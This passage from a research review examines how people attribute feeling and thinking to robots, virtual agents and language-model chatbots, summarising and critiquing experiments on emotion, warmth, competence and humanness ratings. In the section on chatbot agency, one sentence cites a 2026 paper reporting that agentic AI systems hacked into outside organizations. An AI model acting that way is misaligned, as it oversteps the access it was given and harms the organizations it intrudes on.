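In the first study, 151 people in London libraries and cafés read short descriptions of four robots, such as one that learns movements by watching demonstrators. One group also read that the robots could do commercial work, such as guiding customers to products as a salesperson. Another group read that the robots could do social work, such as keeping lonely people company. A control group read nothing about the robots' purpose.

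The second study replaced these jobs with an explicit forecast that the robot would bring either corporate profits or companionship. Each of its 50 participants rated all three kinds of robot. In the third study, 172 online participants saw pictures of robots' heads and shoulders. Half read forecasts of high or low economic value, and half read forecasts of high or low social value. Everyone also rated a robot with no description.

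| Study and description | Emotion | Cognition |
|---|---|---|
| **First study:** social job | 25.9 | 68.3 |
| Commercial job | 13.5 | 68.5 |
| No stated purpose | 11.6 | 64.6 |
| **Second study:** social value | 27.3 | 57.2 |
| Economic value | 17.1 | 58.0 |
| No stated purpose | 18.8 | 56.0 |
| **Third study, social group:** high value | 36.9 | 60.0 |
| Low value | 26.9 | 60.1 |
| No description | 24.7 | 57.2 |
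| **Third study, economic group:** high value | 24.1 | 59.1 |
| Low value | 23.0 | 51.3 |
| No description | 21.9 | 60.1 |

In all three studies, a social purpose raised ascribed emotion by at least 10 points and left cognition essentially unchanged. Economic value did not affect emotion, but low economic value reduced cognition by about 8 points compared with high economic value. High economic value did not raise cognition above the level for a robot with no description. Wang and Krumhuber therefore found that emotion and cognition could each change without the other, a result not found with the quiz, although economic value only lowered cognition.

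The first study is the most persuasive because each participant read about only one kind of robot, which made it harder to guess what the researchers expected. In the other two, participants saw the descriptions side by side, and the robot without a description always came first, so comparisons with it may partly reflect order. The researchers randomized the order of the high-value and low-value descriptions, so this doesn't affect comparisons between those two.

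The emotion questions also closely resembled the description. A reader who learns that a robot offers companionship may infer that it behaves warmly and rate it higher on "being emotional" without believing that it feels anything. Still, the ratings show that a sentence about a robot's purpose is enough to change how people judge it.

### Which robot would people sacrifice?

The fourth study tested whether believing that a robot can feel leads people to protect it. Wang and Krumhuber asked 110 people online to imagine that an electromagnetic wave was about to hit a laboratory containing four robots, and that a shielded room had space for only three. The robots had high or low economic value, or high or low social value. Participants rated how willing they were to sacrifice each robot, and how much pain and sadness they thought it would feel, from 0 to 7.

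| Robot | Pain and sadness | Willingness to sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| High social value | 3.62 | 2.95 |
| High economic value | 2.29 | 3.60 |
| Low social value | 2.43 | 5.56 |
| Low economic value | 2.35 | 5.45 |

Participants were least willing to sacrifice the robot with high social value and expected it to suffer most. Across all the ratings, the more feeling participants ascribed to a robot, the less willing they were to sacrifice it (a correlation of −0.33). The researchers concluded that social value gives robots a claim to protection from harm.

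The table shows that usefulness mattered more than ascribed feeling. People were far less willing to sacrifice the robot with high economic value than the one with low economic value, a difference of 1.85 points. Ascribed feeling can't explain that difference, because they thought the two would suffer equally. At most, it could explain why the companion robot got 0.65 points more protection than the profitable one, and even this is uncertain, because participants might simply value companionship more than profit. The study didn't measure cognition, so it can't show whether ascribed thinking also protects a robot. The choice was also hypothetical, whereas students in the hammer experiment hit a real machine.

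### Machines do not start equal on the two dimensions

In Wang and Krumhuber's studies, participants rated robots with no stated purpose between 56 and 65 out of 100 for cognition, and between 12 and 25 for emotion. These ratings show what people assume about a robot before it does anything. No description raised emotion ratings to the level of cognition ratings. In the first three studies, the highest average for emotion, 36.9, was well below the lowest average for cognition, 51.3.

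The quiz produced a similar result. NAO's average Human Uniqueness score was higher than its average Human Nature score whether or not it showed emotion, although the two scores were close when it did. Both results agree with what Suitner and Haslam's group had found about robots in three countries.

Wang and Krumhuber trace this starting point to the history of robots, which people see as tools because manufacturers built them for factories. Participants rated robots with no stated purpose much the same as those with a commercial purpose, which suggests that they assumed a commercial purpose by default. A separate group of 56 people who checked the first study's descriptions rated even the companion robots higher on economic value (67.3) than on social value (59.5).

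The quiz and the description studies predate today's language models. An operator triggered NAO's prepared replies, and Wang and Krumhuber's participants did not interact with a machine. People who now talk to chatbots every day may start from different assumptions, so the ratings from 2014 and 2018 are not a baseline for current systems.

The unequal starting ratings help explain why emotion and intelligence had such different effects. A robot that cheers or keeps lonely people company does something people don't expect of a machine, and its rating for feeling has a lot of room to rise. A robot that answers quiz questions correctly or earns money does what people already expect, so its rating for thinking rises little. By the same reasoning, a robot's rating for thinking can fall more easily than it can rise, as it did when participants read that a robot had low economic value. Expectations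 don't explain everything, though, because the ratings for thinking were far below 100 and could have risen.

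## Why can one behaviour raise one dimension and lower the other?

In the quiz and interview experiments, emotion and friendliness raised a robot's Human Nature score and hardly changed its Human Uniqueness score. But Ghafurian and colleagues found that an animated character's Human Uniqueness score fell sharply when her emotions had nothing to do with what was happening. Her Human Nature score seemed, if anything, higher than when she showed no emotion, although the evidence for this is much weaker.

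### A game against Aria

The researchers recruited people in North America through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants played against Aria, an animated woman who sits facing the player and was originally built for speech and language therapy. The researchers excluded six people who failed attention checks and one who could not hear Aria, leaving 117 players.

The game was a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the player and Aria secretly chose either to give the other two coins or to take one coin for themselves. If both gave, each got two coins, and if both took, each got one. If only one took, the taker got three and the giver got nothing. Taking always earned one coin more than giving in that round, but two players who kept taking ended up with less than two who kept giving. Players earned a fixed 70 cents plus five cents per coin. There were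 25 rounds, but the researchers announced "up to 30" so that nobody could plan to take in the last one.

Aria's strategy was always "tit for two tats", which means that she gave unless the player had taken in both of the last two rounds. Her emotions came in three versions, and each participant met only one:

- **Fitting emotions.** Her face and words followed from what had just happened in the game.
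- **Random emotions.** A program drew one of 20 emotions each round, whatever had happened.
- **No emotion.** She blinked and moved her head a little, but her expression stayed neutral and she never spoke.

Afterwards, participants rated her on the 18-question humanness questionnaire and said how much they had enjoyed the game.

### How the fitting emotions followed from the game

The fitting emotions came from the OCC model, a theory by the psychologists Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins. It treats an emotion as a reaction to how events turn out and to what people do. Ghafurian and colleagues turned it into rules based on both players' moves and on the emotion the player reported each round by choosing an emoji.

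Suppose both gave in the previous round. Now Aria gives again, but the player takes and chooses an emoji that shows no regret. Aria gets nothing and the player gets three coins. The rules produce these emotions:

- distress, because Aria got fewer than two coins
- resentment, because the player did well at her expense
- pride, because giving was the right thing to do
- reproach, because taking was not
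- anger, which the model defines as distress combined with reproach
- disappointment, because the player had given last time
- fear, because the next rounds now look worse.

The program picks one of the seven at random. Suppose it picks anger. It looks the word up in a dictionary of emotion words that 1,027 students rated on how good, powerful and active they are. These three ratings place each emotion at a point in a three-dimensional space. The program measures how far anger lies from six reference emotions and sets the muscles of Aria's face accordingly. Disgust lies closer to anger than fear does (1.7 units against 3.1), so her face should look angry with a trace of disgust. The program also has her speak whichever sentence in a prepared set is closest in meaning to the word "anger".

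A further rule sets her next move. *Role of Emotions in Perception of Humanness of Virtual Agents* (Ghafurian, Budnarain and Hoey, 2019), a short conference version of the study, uses this same round as an example. Aria copes with a sudden betrayal by "denial", roughly, thinking that things may not be so bad, and gives again. If the player had shown regret, reproach and anger would have dropped out and hope would have replaced fear, but she would still have given. The rules always lead to the same move as tit for two tats.

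The two emotional versions differed less than their names suggest. The program picked emotions from a list, so the "fitting" Aria could look proud just after the player had cheated her. The random emotions also sometimes suited the situation by chance. When both sides keep giving, eight of the 20 emotions are appropriate, including joy, hope and gratitude, so a random draw would fit about 40% of the time.

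### What happened to the two scores

The researchers used a separate statistical model for each dimension, with the fitting emotions as the baseline. Both models adjusted for age, gender, bonus and the participant's general tendency to anthropomorphize. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Comparison | Human Nature | Human Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| No emotion, compared with fitting emotions | −0.786* | −0.495 |
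| Random emotions, compared with fitting emotions | −0.434 | −2.285* |
| Random emotions, compared with no emotion (derived) | +0.352 | −1.790 |

As the study's abstract reports, fitting emotions significantly improved both dimensions, but relative to different conditions. They raised Human Nature compared with showing no emotions, and Human Uniqueness compared with showing random ones.

The bottom row would show a single behaviour moving the two scores in opposite directions. It comes from subtracting the first row from the second, and the researchers' reported models do not test this difference. Yet the researchers rely on it when they conclude that any display of emotion, even a random one, improved Human Nature, and that random emotions were worse than none for Human Uniqueness.

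The three groups were about equal in size, so the margin of error for this comparison should be close to the margins for the other two. On that assumption, a rough 95% confidence interval for the change in Human Uniqueness is −3.1 to −0.5, so random emotions probably lowered it. The interval for Human Nature is about −0.3 to 1.0, which includes zero, so the evidence that random emotions also raised Human Nature is weak.

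Another problem with the comparison is that the Aria without emotion was also silent. A character who talks may seem warmer and livelier than one who doesn't, even if her words express no feeling, so speech alone could explain why Aria scored higher on Human Nature with fitting emotions than with none. This problem doesn't affect the drop in Human Uniqueness from fitting to random emotions, because Aria spoke in both conditions.

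In the table, random emotions lowered Human Uniqueness about three times as much as silence lowered Human Nature (−2.285 and −0.786), but the gap is smaller when the effects are measured in standard errors (3.5 and 2.3). Participants' ratings were much more spread out on Human Uniqueness, where the standard errors are almost twice as large. In the conference paper's graph of the group averages, the Human Uniqueness axis runs from 0 to 3 and the Human Nature axis only from about −0.5 to 0.5.

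Older participants rated every version of Aria higher on Human Nature, and a 17-year age difference had about the same effect as the difference between Aria showing fitting emotions and showing none. Ghafurian and colleagues suggest this is because younger people have seen more game characters and expect more of them.

### Enjoyment and cooperation

Participants who gave Aria higher Human Nature scores enjoyed the game more. Each extra point of Human Nature was associated with 0.475 more points of enjoyment, compared with 0.047 for Human Uniqueness, which was not significant. The researchers interpret this as an effect of perceived Human Nature on enjoyment. But participants rated both Aria and their enjoyment after the game, so it could equally be that those who had fun described Aria as warmer.

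Cooperation is a firmer measure than ratings because it records what people did. According to the University of Waterloo's *Moojan Ghafurian, Neil Budnarain and Jesse Hoey make AI more human* (2019), players cooperated in 20 of 25 rounds with the Aria that showed fitting emotions, 17 with the one that showed no emotion and 16 with the one that showed random emotions. Only the difference between fitting and random emotions was significant. The three versions rank in the same order on Human Uniqueness, but not on Human Nature. This might mean that people cooperate with an agent that seems sensible and enjoy one that seems warm, but the one-round gap between no emotion and random emotions is too small to support that, and the researchers report no estimate linking either rating to cooperation.

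They treat cooperation as a sign of trust, but in this game it could also mean that the player had missed a weakness in Aria's strategy. Aria overlooks a single betrayal, so a player who alternates between taking and giving never provokes her and earns 63 coins over 25 rounds, compared with 50 for giving every round. Some participants may have given less because they worked this out.

People with a stronger general tendency to anthropomorphize cooperated less. The researchers suggest that these people found Aria almost human and therefore unsettling, an effect known as the uncanny valley, but did not test this.

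### Human Nature needs feeling, Human Uniqueness needs feeling that fits

According to Ghafurian and colleagues, any sign of feeling raises an agent's Human Nature because it sets the agent apart from a machine. Human Uniqueness depends on whether the feeling makes sense in the situation. A person who gloats after a fair exchange or weeps at good news seems irrational or childish, which lowers Human Uniqueness because that dimension includes rationality and maturity.

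This explanation is consistent with the quiz study by Złotowski and colleagues, in which the NAO robot's emotions always matched its results and Human Uniqueness did not fall significantly.

But the Aria experiment varied the pleasantness of her emotions as well as their fit. When both sides keep giving, all eight fitting emotions are pleasant, and 11 of the other 12 are unpleasant or hostile, such as reproach, anger and gloating. Because players mostly cooperated, the fitting Aria looked pleased for most of the game, while the random Aria looked upset or hostile about half the time. Participants may have rated the random Aria lower because she was rude to a cooperative partner, not because she was inconsistent. Civility is also on the Human Uniqueness list, so either explanation could account for the drop.

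An experiment with the humanoid robot Pepper varied fit more directly. People watched happy, sad and surprising film clips with the robot, which then reacted to them. Its voice and body both matched the clip's emotion, both contradicted it, or contradicted each other. *Multimodal Integration of Emotional Signals from Voice, Body, and Context* (Tsiourti et al., 2019) reports that mismatched reactions made the robot seem unintelligent or incapable of empathy, and much less likable and believable. The explanation predicts the loss of apparent intelligence, which falls under Human Uniqueness. The loss of apparent empathy is harder to explain, because empathy is closer to warmth. If emotion that does not fit also makes an agent seem cold, then showing emotion is not enough to raise Human Nature. The study did not use Haslam's dimensions, so it can't settle the point.

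*EmoACT* raises a similar difficulty. Its robot, also a Pepper, told stories with people and showed emotions that a program computed from the listener's expression, gaze and distance. The less expressive version displayed emotion only after the listener made a choice in the story. It scored higher for agency but not for experience, and several people described it as frenetic and unnatural. People apparently have to recognize a display as emotion before they attribute feeling to the robot. The evidence is thin, as the experiment had 14 participants and the researchers accepted results with up to a 10% probability of arising by chance.

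### Gestures that contradict speech

If Human Uniqueness requires behaviour that makes sense, a robot that points the wrong way should score lower on it. Salem, Eyssel and colleagues (2013) tested such a robot in *To Err is Human(-like)* but measured only Human Nature.

In one experiment, 62 people in Germany were asked to help a friend who was moving house by putting nine kitchen items into cupboards. A Honda humanoid robot told them where each item went. For one group, the robot spoke without moving. For another, it added 21 gestures that matched its words. For the last group, 11 of the 21 gestures were wrong, so the robot might say "put it up there" while pointing down.

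| Measure | Speech only | Matching gestures | Partly wrong gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Nature (1–5) | 1.98 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Likability (1–5) | 3.69 | 3.92 | 4.36 |
| Would like to live with the robot (1–5) | 2.63 | 2.95 | 3.90 |
| Objects not correctly placed | 2.8% | 2.7% | 11.1% |

The robot with partly wrong gestures led people to misplace about one object in nine, and those people rated their own competence lower than other participants rated theirs. They still gave the robot the highest scores for Human Nature and likability, and were keenest to live with it. Several told the experimenter afterwards that it was "cheeky" or had been trying to fool them. Salem and colleagues suggest that people may look for intentions behind unpredictable behaviour to make sense of it, or may see mistakes as human because they think of machines as precise.

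Human Nature ratings differed significantly only between wrong gestures and no movement. The difference between wrong and matching gestures was 0.40, which could be chance. So the experiment shows that a moving robot seems more human than a motionless one even when some of its movements are wrong, but it is only weak evidence that the errors themselves made the robot seem more human.

The questionnaire may also have contributed, because its ten Human Nature traits include "distractible", "nervous" and "impatient". A robot that points down while saying "up" might well seem distractible, which would raise its Human Nature score without making it seem warmer.

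The likability scale gives some indication of how the robot's wrong gestures would have affected Human Uniqueness, because it averaged "polite", "sympathetic" and "humble", and two of those are Human Uniqueness traits. The average was 0.67 higher when the robot made wrong gestures than when it only spoke, so the errors probably didn't make it seem rude or arrogant. People seem to have forgiven the robot's gestures more readily than Aria's emotions, perhaps because an odd gesture in a five-minute kitchen task looks like a joke or a slip, while gloating at a partner who has just been generous looks like bad character.

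Unpredictability does not always affect the two dimensions differently. In a 2011 experiment, Friederike Eyssel and two colleagues told people they would meet a robot that behaved either predictably or unpredictably. Those expecting the unpredictable robot attributed more human characteristics to it. Złotowski and colleagues report that the experiment found no difference between Human Nature and Human Uniqueness. The participants had not yet met the robot, so they had not seen it do anything foolish. Unpredictability may make an agent seem less rational only after people have watched it behave oddly.

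### Machines have more room to rise on one dimension and to fall on the other

People expect different amounts of emotion and rationality from machines. This helped to explain the quiz results and might also explain the results for Aria. If so, emotion would exceed people's expectations and raise Human Nature, while irrational behaviour would fall short of them and lower Human Uniqueness.

If so, Human Uniqueness should fall whenever a machine turns out to be less competent or less well behaved than people assumed. The earlier robot experiments give this little support, because neither cheating in a game nor giving wrong quiz answers lowered the score significantly, although the effect of cheating was close to significant.

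Expectations also don't explain why random emotions lowered Aria's Human Uniqueness and silence didn't. Both versions played identically and started with the same reputation, so something about the emotions themselves must have caused the difference. Expectations can still help explain the size of that difference, and why fitting emotions produced an uncertain gain of only 0.495 in Human Uniqueness over silence.

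### People judge competence by results

The remaining explanation is that people infer rationality from how things turn out for them. Ghafurian and colleagues offer this explanation for their finding that a participant's bonus was related to Human Uniqueness but not Human Nature scores. They suggest that participants held Aria responsible for their earnings and took a higher bonus as a sign that she had performed better.

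That should make Human Uniqueness rise with the bonus, but the estimate is −2.821, so participants who earned more rated Aria as less rational, civil and mature. The researchers do not discuss the negative sign.

Aria's forgiving strategy is a better explanation for the negative link. Because Aria never retaliates, a player who takes in every other round earns $3.15, against $2.50 for constant giving. She must look naive to that player, since she keeps giving coins to someone who exploits her. If the model measures the bonus in dollars, the extra 65 cents would go with a drop of about 1.8 points, as large as the estimated gap between random emotions and none. This explanation is a guess, which a record of each player's moves could test.

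Results can't be the full explanation. The drop for random emotions was still large after adjusting for the bonus, though the adjustment is imperfect because Aria's emotions affected how people played, which determined the bonus. The kitchen experiment is stronger evidence because the robot that caused the most mistakes was also the one people liked best.

### Misplaced emotion in chatbots

A chatbot can also gain on one dimension and lose on the other. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot that displayed its "thinking" before it answered. When the thinking emphasized expertise, users praised the chatbot's logical answers and solid advice. Some called it "robotic", which a few meant as a compliment because they wanted a neutral source. Others felt that it lacked empathy and had dismissed them, and they were less willing to follow its suggestions.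 This complaint was most apparent when the problem concerned feelings, which suggests that warmth depends partly on whether the chatbot's style fits the problem. Although these are comments rather than scores, they show the reverse of Aria's case, since the reasoning impressed people and the lack of warmth put some of them off.

*Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) varied how much emotion a chatbot expressed after making errors. One version expressed sorrow, self-blame and helplessness, while another stated the causes of the errors flatly. Because regret suits an error, the study can't show what happens when a chatbot expresses the wrong emotion. A chatbot equivalent to the random Aria would sound delighted about the error, or sorry when the user reports good news.

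### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The Aria game needs only a few changes. The version without emotion should speak in neutral sentences, so that speech no longer differs between the groups. Each player in the mismatched group should see, instead of random emotions, the same emotions that an Aria with fitting emotions showed another player, but in shuffled order. Both groups would then see the same mix of pleasant and unpleasant emotions, and only the timing would differ.

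The researchers could also make Aria generous in half the games and stingy in the other half, so that earnings vary independently of her emotions. They could ask people to rate her before and after the game, and have half of them read beforehand that she is an early prototype that often behaves strangely.

The three explanations then predict different results. If fit matters, shuffled emotions should lower Human Uniqueness however much the player earns, and leave Human Nature above the neutral speaker's. If people judge by results, Human Uniqueness should follow Aria's generosity, and shuffling should make little difference. If expectations matter, the drop in Human Uniqueness should be smaller among people who had read that she behaves strangely, because they expected less of her. All three could be partly right, and the design would show how much each contributes.

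The estimated rise in Human Nature from no emotions to random emotions was 0.35. To detect a rise that small, the experiment would need nearly 300 participants for each version of Aria, compared with about 39 in 2019.

The table shows how each behaviour affected the two dimensions. "No clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant, though a small experiment can miss a real difference.

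| Behaviour | Compared with | Human Nature | Human Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting emotions and speech (Ghafurian and colleagues) | Silence, no emotion | Higher | No clear change |
| Random emotions (Ghafurian and colleagues) | Fitting emotions | No clear change | Lower |
| Random emotions (Ghafurian and colleagues) | Silence, no emotion | Perhaps higher (derived) | Probably lower (derived) |
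| Cheering and drooping at quiz results (Złotowski and colleagues) | Saying "OK" | Higher | No clear change |
| Wrong quiz answers (Złotowski and colleagues) | Right answers | No clear change | No clear change |
| Partly wrong gestures (Salem and colleagues) | Speech without movement | Higher | Not measured |
| Partly wrong gestures (Salem and colleagues) | Matching gestures | No clear change | Not measured |
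| Reactions that contradict a film clip (Tsiourti et al.) | Matching reactions | Not measured, but seemed less empathic | Not measured, but seemed less intelligent |
| Visible expert-style thinking (*Watching AI Think*) | No direct comparison, users' comments only | Some found it cold | Many found it logical |

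## Do language-model chatbots show the same split?

When researchers ask people directly, most don't credit a language model such as ChatGPT with feeling as readily as with thinking. This is so even though the model composes a new reply to almost any message, and the reply can be sympathetic as well as correct, which might lead people to credit it with both. The robots in the earlier experiments spoke prepared lines, and some existed only as descriptions.

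### What people assume about chatbots

The comparison of AI systems by Ladak and colleagues included three chatbots based on language models: ChatGPT, the companion chatbot Replika, and Wysa, which offers mental health support. Each participant saw a random 13 of the 26 entities, each with a name, an image and a two-sentence description. For agency, participants rated how far each entity can make plans and work towards goals, and how far it can exercise self-control. For experience, they rated how far it can feel pain and how far it can feel pleasure. The table shows the extreme ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

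| Entity | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-rated AI system | 21.9 (Jennie, a robot puppy) | 4.9 (Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner) |
| Highest-rated AI system | 39.4 (Cicero, which plays Diplomacy) | 16.9 (Jennie) |
| Lowest-rated entity of all | 4.0 (a rock) | 3.6 (a plate) |
| Adult human | 93.7 | 96.9 |

Every AI system scored higher on agency than any of them scored on experience. Jennie scored lowest of the AI systems on agency and highest on experience, so a lifelike body that responds to touch can make a machine seem more able to feel without making it seem better at planning.

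The three chatbots had similar agency scores, around the middle of the AI systems. Participants saw more agency in programs that play chess and Diplomacy, in a self-driving Tesla, and in AgentGPT, which was described as carrying out tasks autonomously. ChatGPT was described only as able to converse, answer questions and provide information, which is now out of date. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that agentic systems from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organizations in 2026. People who know about such incidents might rate a chatbot's ability to plan more highly.

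Replika scored slightly higher on experience than ChatGPT and Wysa. Ladak and colleagues suggest that this is because Replika expresses more emotion. But Replika and Wysa were both described as empathic in the study, and Wysa scored no higher than ChatGPT. Replika's humanlike virtual body might explain the difference better, since Wysa appears as a penguin. Either way, Wysa's supportive purpose did less to raise its rating than a social purpose did for Wang and Krumhuber's robots.

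Even when the average is low, a minority may disagree. In a representative American survey by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, which Ladak's team cites, 10% of respondents believed ChatGPT is sentient, meaning it can have positive and negative experiences.

Direct questions may also miss people's unstated assumptions. According to *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026), most indirect indicators of how people see a robot's mind, such as their predictions of its behaviour, differ from what they say about it directly, but the indicators of feeling match. If the same holds for chatbots, the very low scores for experience are more trustworthy than the moderate scores for agency.

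### A few replies or a short video can raise both

Ladak and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Jacobs and colleagues, in which participants rated ChatGPT higher on agency than on experience. Both ratings rose after participants saw three short prompts with ChatGPT's replies.

In the robot quiz, the researchers could vary the robot's gestures and answers separately, but a chatbot's written reply is harder to split up this way. The same sentence can show that the chatbot interpreted a question correctly and also seem friendly, so a rise in both ratings doesn't show that people treat thinking and feeling as one thing.

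Descriptions of chatbots can also change both judgements. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 American adults without expertise in computing to watch either no video or one of three videos presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. The videos were all under five minutes long and had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how the models learn from data. Participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

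People who saw the companion video credited language models with more cognitive and emotional capacity than the other groups did. The machine and tool videos did not change these ratings, perhaps because most people already see language models as machines or tools. A second study, with 604 people nine months later, replicated the findings.

This seems to contradict Wang and Krumhuber, whose companion robots gained on emotion but not on cognition, but the two studies described their companions differently. Wang and Krumhuber's readers learned that a robot could offer company. Chen and colleagues based their companion video on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which explains a system's behaviour by its beliefs and aims, so viewers heard that the model might have intentions as well as be good company. A video that described a chatbot as kind but without aims of its own would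 better test whether the two judgements move separately.

Chatbot users also disagree most about intentions. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) reports a survey in which 89% of participants said they had interacted with an AI agent that seemed socially intelligent, and nearly all of these had a chatbot in mind. Participants rated acting with purpose and intent lowest of the agents' abilities, and they split almost evenly between agreeing that the agents have it, disagreeing, and choosing neither. The low rating fits Haslam's scheme, which puts a will of one's own under Human Nature, better than the mind survey's, which puts planning under Agency.

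### Varying a chatbot's warmth, competence and empathy

The closest counterpart to the robot quiz is an experiment by Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. They instructed a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 to show more or less of certain qualities, and 115 people in the Los Angeles area talked to it. The participants knew they were talking to an AI, and their average age was 21.

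For 58 participants, the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth (friendliness, kindness and sincerity) and competence (intelligence, skill and efficiency). For the other 57, they varied its cognitive empathy (grasping another person's point of view) and affective empathy (sharing the person's feelings). Each quality had a minimal, a medium and a maximal level, making nine combinations for each pair of qualities. Each participant interacted with each combination twice, for 18 interactions per person and 2,070 in total. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 7 once per combination, so the analysis used about 1,000 sets of ratings. Each person discussed one topic: biology, nineteenth-century American history, healthy living or relationships.

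The table shows how much each rating rose when the quality went from its minimal to its maximal level.

| Rating | Warmth | Competence | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How human-like | 1.31 | No clear effect | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Trust | 0.60 | 2.31 | 0.50 | No clear effect |
| Usefulness | 0.53 | 3.02 | 0.87 | No clear effect |
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

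Competence had by far the largest effects on trust and usefulness, and warmth had the largest effect on how human the chatbot seemed. Most of the gain from warmth came between the minimal and medium levels, so a friendly chatbot seems a good deal more human than an unfriendly one and nearly as human as an effusive one.

Emotion also made NAO seem more human in the robot quiz, while correct answers did not. But the quiz had only 35 participants, and even the robot that gave wrong answers seemed fairly clever. Kadambi and colleagues' evidence is much stronger in both respects. Their most and least competent chatbots differed by almost three points out of seven in perceived competence, and the reported statistics imply that any difference in human-likeness between the competence levels was smaller than about a quarter of a point.

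This result is also evidence that people don't treat "human" as a general compliment when they judge chatbots. Formanowicz and colleagues suggested that people hear the word that way, but if this extended to chatbots, a more competent chatbot should have seemed more human.

The experiment can't show that competence leaves Human Uniqueness unchanged, because participants answered a single question about how human-like the chatbot was. People probably read "human-like", when applied to a chatbot, as "unlike a machine", which is closer to Human Nature. A competent chatbot might still seem more rational and mature.

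### Did people notice the qualities separately?

Participants also rated how warm, competent and empathic the chatbot was. Each instruction changed ratings of other qualities besides the one it named. The figures are again the rise from the minimal to the maximal level.

| Instruction varied | Seemed warm | Seemed competent | Seemed to share my feelings | Seemed to understand my perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
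| Warmth | 2.83 | 0.40 | 1.68 | 1.33 |
| Competence | 0.86 | 2.97 | 0.45 | 1.02 |
| Affective empathy | 1.31 | No clear effect | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.32 | 0.80 | No clear effect | 0.31 |

The warmth and competence instructions worked largely as intended, but the cognitive empathy instruction did not. It raised perceived competence more than twice as much as it raised the impression that the chatbot understood the user's perspective, and the affective empathy instruction raised that impression more. One of the study's main conclusions is that cognitive empathy improved every judgement, including trust and usefulness, but those gains may come mostly from replies that seemed more capable. Competence alone can't explain why cognitive empathy also made the chatbot seem slightly more human, since the competence instruction had no such effect.

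The competent chatbot also seemed 0.86 points warmer, perhaps because a useful answer feels considerate, but it seemed no more human. Friendliness that people infer from good help may make a chatbot seem less human than friendliness in its tone does. Spillovers like this one, from competence to warmth, could also mean that users merge humanlike qualities into one impression instead of judging them on separate dimensions.

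The researchers found no significant evidence that the effect of warmth on human-likeness depended on competence (p = 0.15). This result doesn't support their conclusion that the most human-like chatbots were both warm and competent, and that warmth without competence made a chatbot seem less human.

Human-likeness ratings also varied with the topic of conversation. In the warmth and competence group, people who discussed healthy living or relationships rated the chatbot 4.09, compared with 3.32 for those who discussed biology or history. The empathy group showed a similar gap. Trust, usefulness and perceived competence did not differ between topics, so a change of subject can make a chatbot seem more human without making it seem more competent. The topic difference also fits users' complaints in *Watching AI Think*, where a cold, expert style bothered people most when the problem concerned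 feelings.

Each participant met nine versions of the chatbot in a row, which makes differences easier to notice than in everyday use of a single chatbot. The participants were also mostly young and from one city, so the effects may not carry over elsewhere. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, found that humanlike design led people to anthropomorphize AI more, but its effects on trust and engagement varied around the world. Their results at least agree with Kadambi and colleagues that seeming human and earning trust are different.

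### Haslam's dimensions and a similar-sounding pair

None of these studies explicitly examined Human Nature and Human Uniqueness, but *From Assistants to Digital Beings* (2025) applies the two dimensions to language-model chatbots. It uses dehumanization research to examine how a chatbot's humanlike traits affect how human it seems and how anxious users feel about AI.

Anxiety is a useful outcome to study alongside the two dimensions because either could plausibly cause it. A chatbot that seems to have emotions undermines the distinction people draw between themselves and machines. One that seems rational and self-controlled is less surprising, but it may worry people who fear for their jobs. An overall humanness rating can't separate these two sources of anxiety.

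*Dual humanness and trust in conversational AI* (Hu, Lu and Gong, 2021) uses "dual humanness" to mean how human a voice assistant sounds and how humanlike its understanding of speech is. Neither corresponds to one of Haslam's dimensions. A humanlike voice can sound warm or cold, and good comprehension is at most a small part of Human Uniqueness.

Their finding is still relevant because it shows that people can judge one agent as humanlike in one respect and machine-like in another. The researchers surveyed users and grouped them by their pattern of answers. Some found the assistant humanlike in both respects, some found it machine-like in both, and a third group had an uneven impression. Users with uneven impressions had less trust in the assistant's morality. A humanlike voice was also no longer linked to greater trust in its competence when users thought it understood them poorly. Because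 this was a survey, it can't establish that the mismatch caused the lower trust.

### Agents compared with human partners

People usually give an agent less credit for competence than a person who performs equally well, which is not what we would expect if they readily see machines as good at thinking. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, combined 146 studies from 2003 to 2024 that compared people's responses to a human partner and to an agent that performed the task equally well. The agents included robots, virtual characters and chatbots.

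Agents scored 0.46 standard deviations lower than human partners on competence and 0.35 lower on likeability, which covers warmth and friendliness (both gaps are Hedges' g). The competence gap means that roughly two-thirds of ratings of human partners would be above the average rating for an agent. The confidence intervals for the two gaps overlap heavily, so there is no sign here that people mark agents down more for warmth than for competence.

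This conflicts less with the other results than it seems to, because Ladak and colleagues compared two capacities within the same machine, while Zhou and colleagues compared a machine with a person on one capacity at a time. A machine can seem better at planning than at feeling and still fall short of a person on both. Even Cicero's agency score was 54 points below an adult human's. The ratings also cover different things. Someone can like a chatbot's friendly manner without believing that it can be hurt, so a modest gap in likeability is compatible with a very large gap in experience. In the five studies that measured perceived empathy, agents did not score significantly lower than people, which suggests that users can praise supportive behaviour whether or not they believe the agent feels anything.

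Much of the competence gap also comes from machines unlike chatbots. The gap was 0.67 for physical agents and 0.23 for virtual ones. When the agent and the human partner looked the same, or neither could be seen, the gaps in competence (0.17) and likeability (0.06) were no longer statistically significant. Text chat is close to this situation. Many of the studies also predate current language models, so we can't tell from them how large the gap is for a chatbot that outperforms most people on the task.

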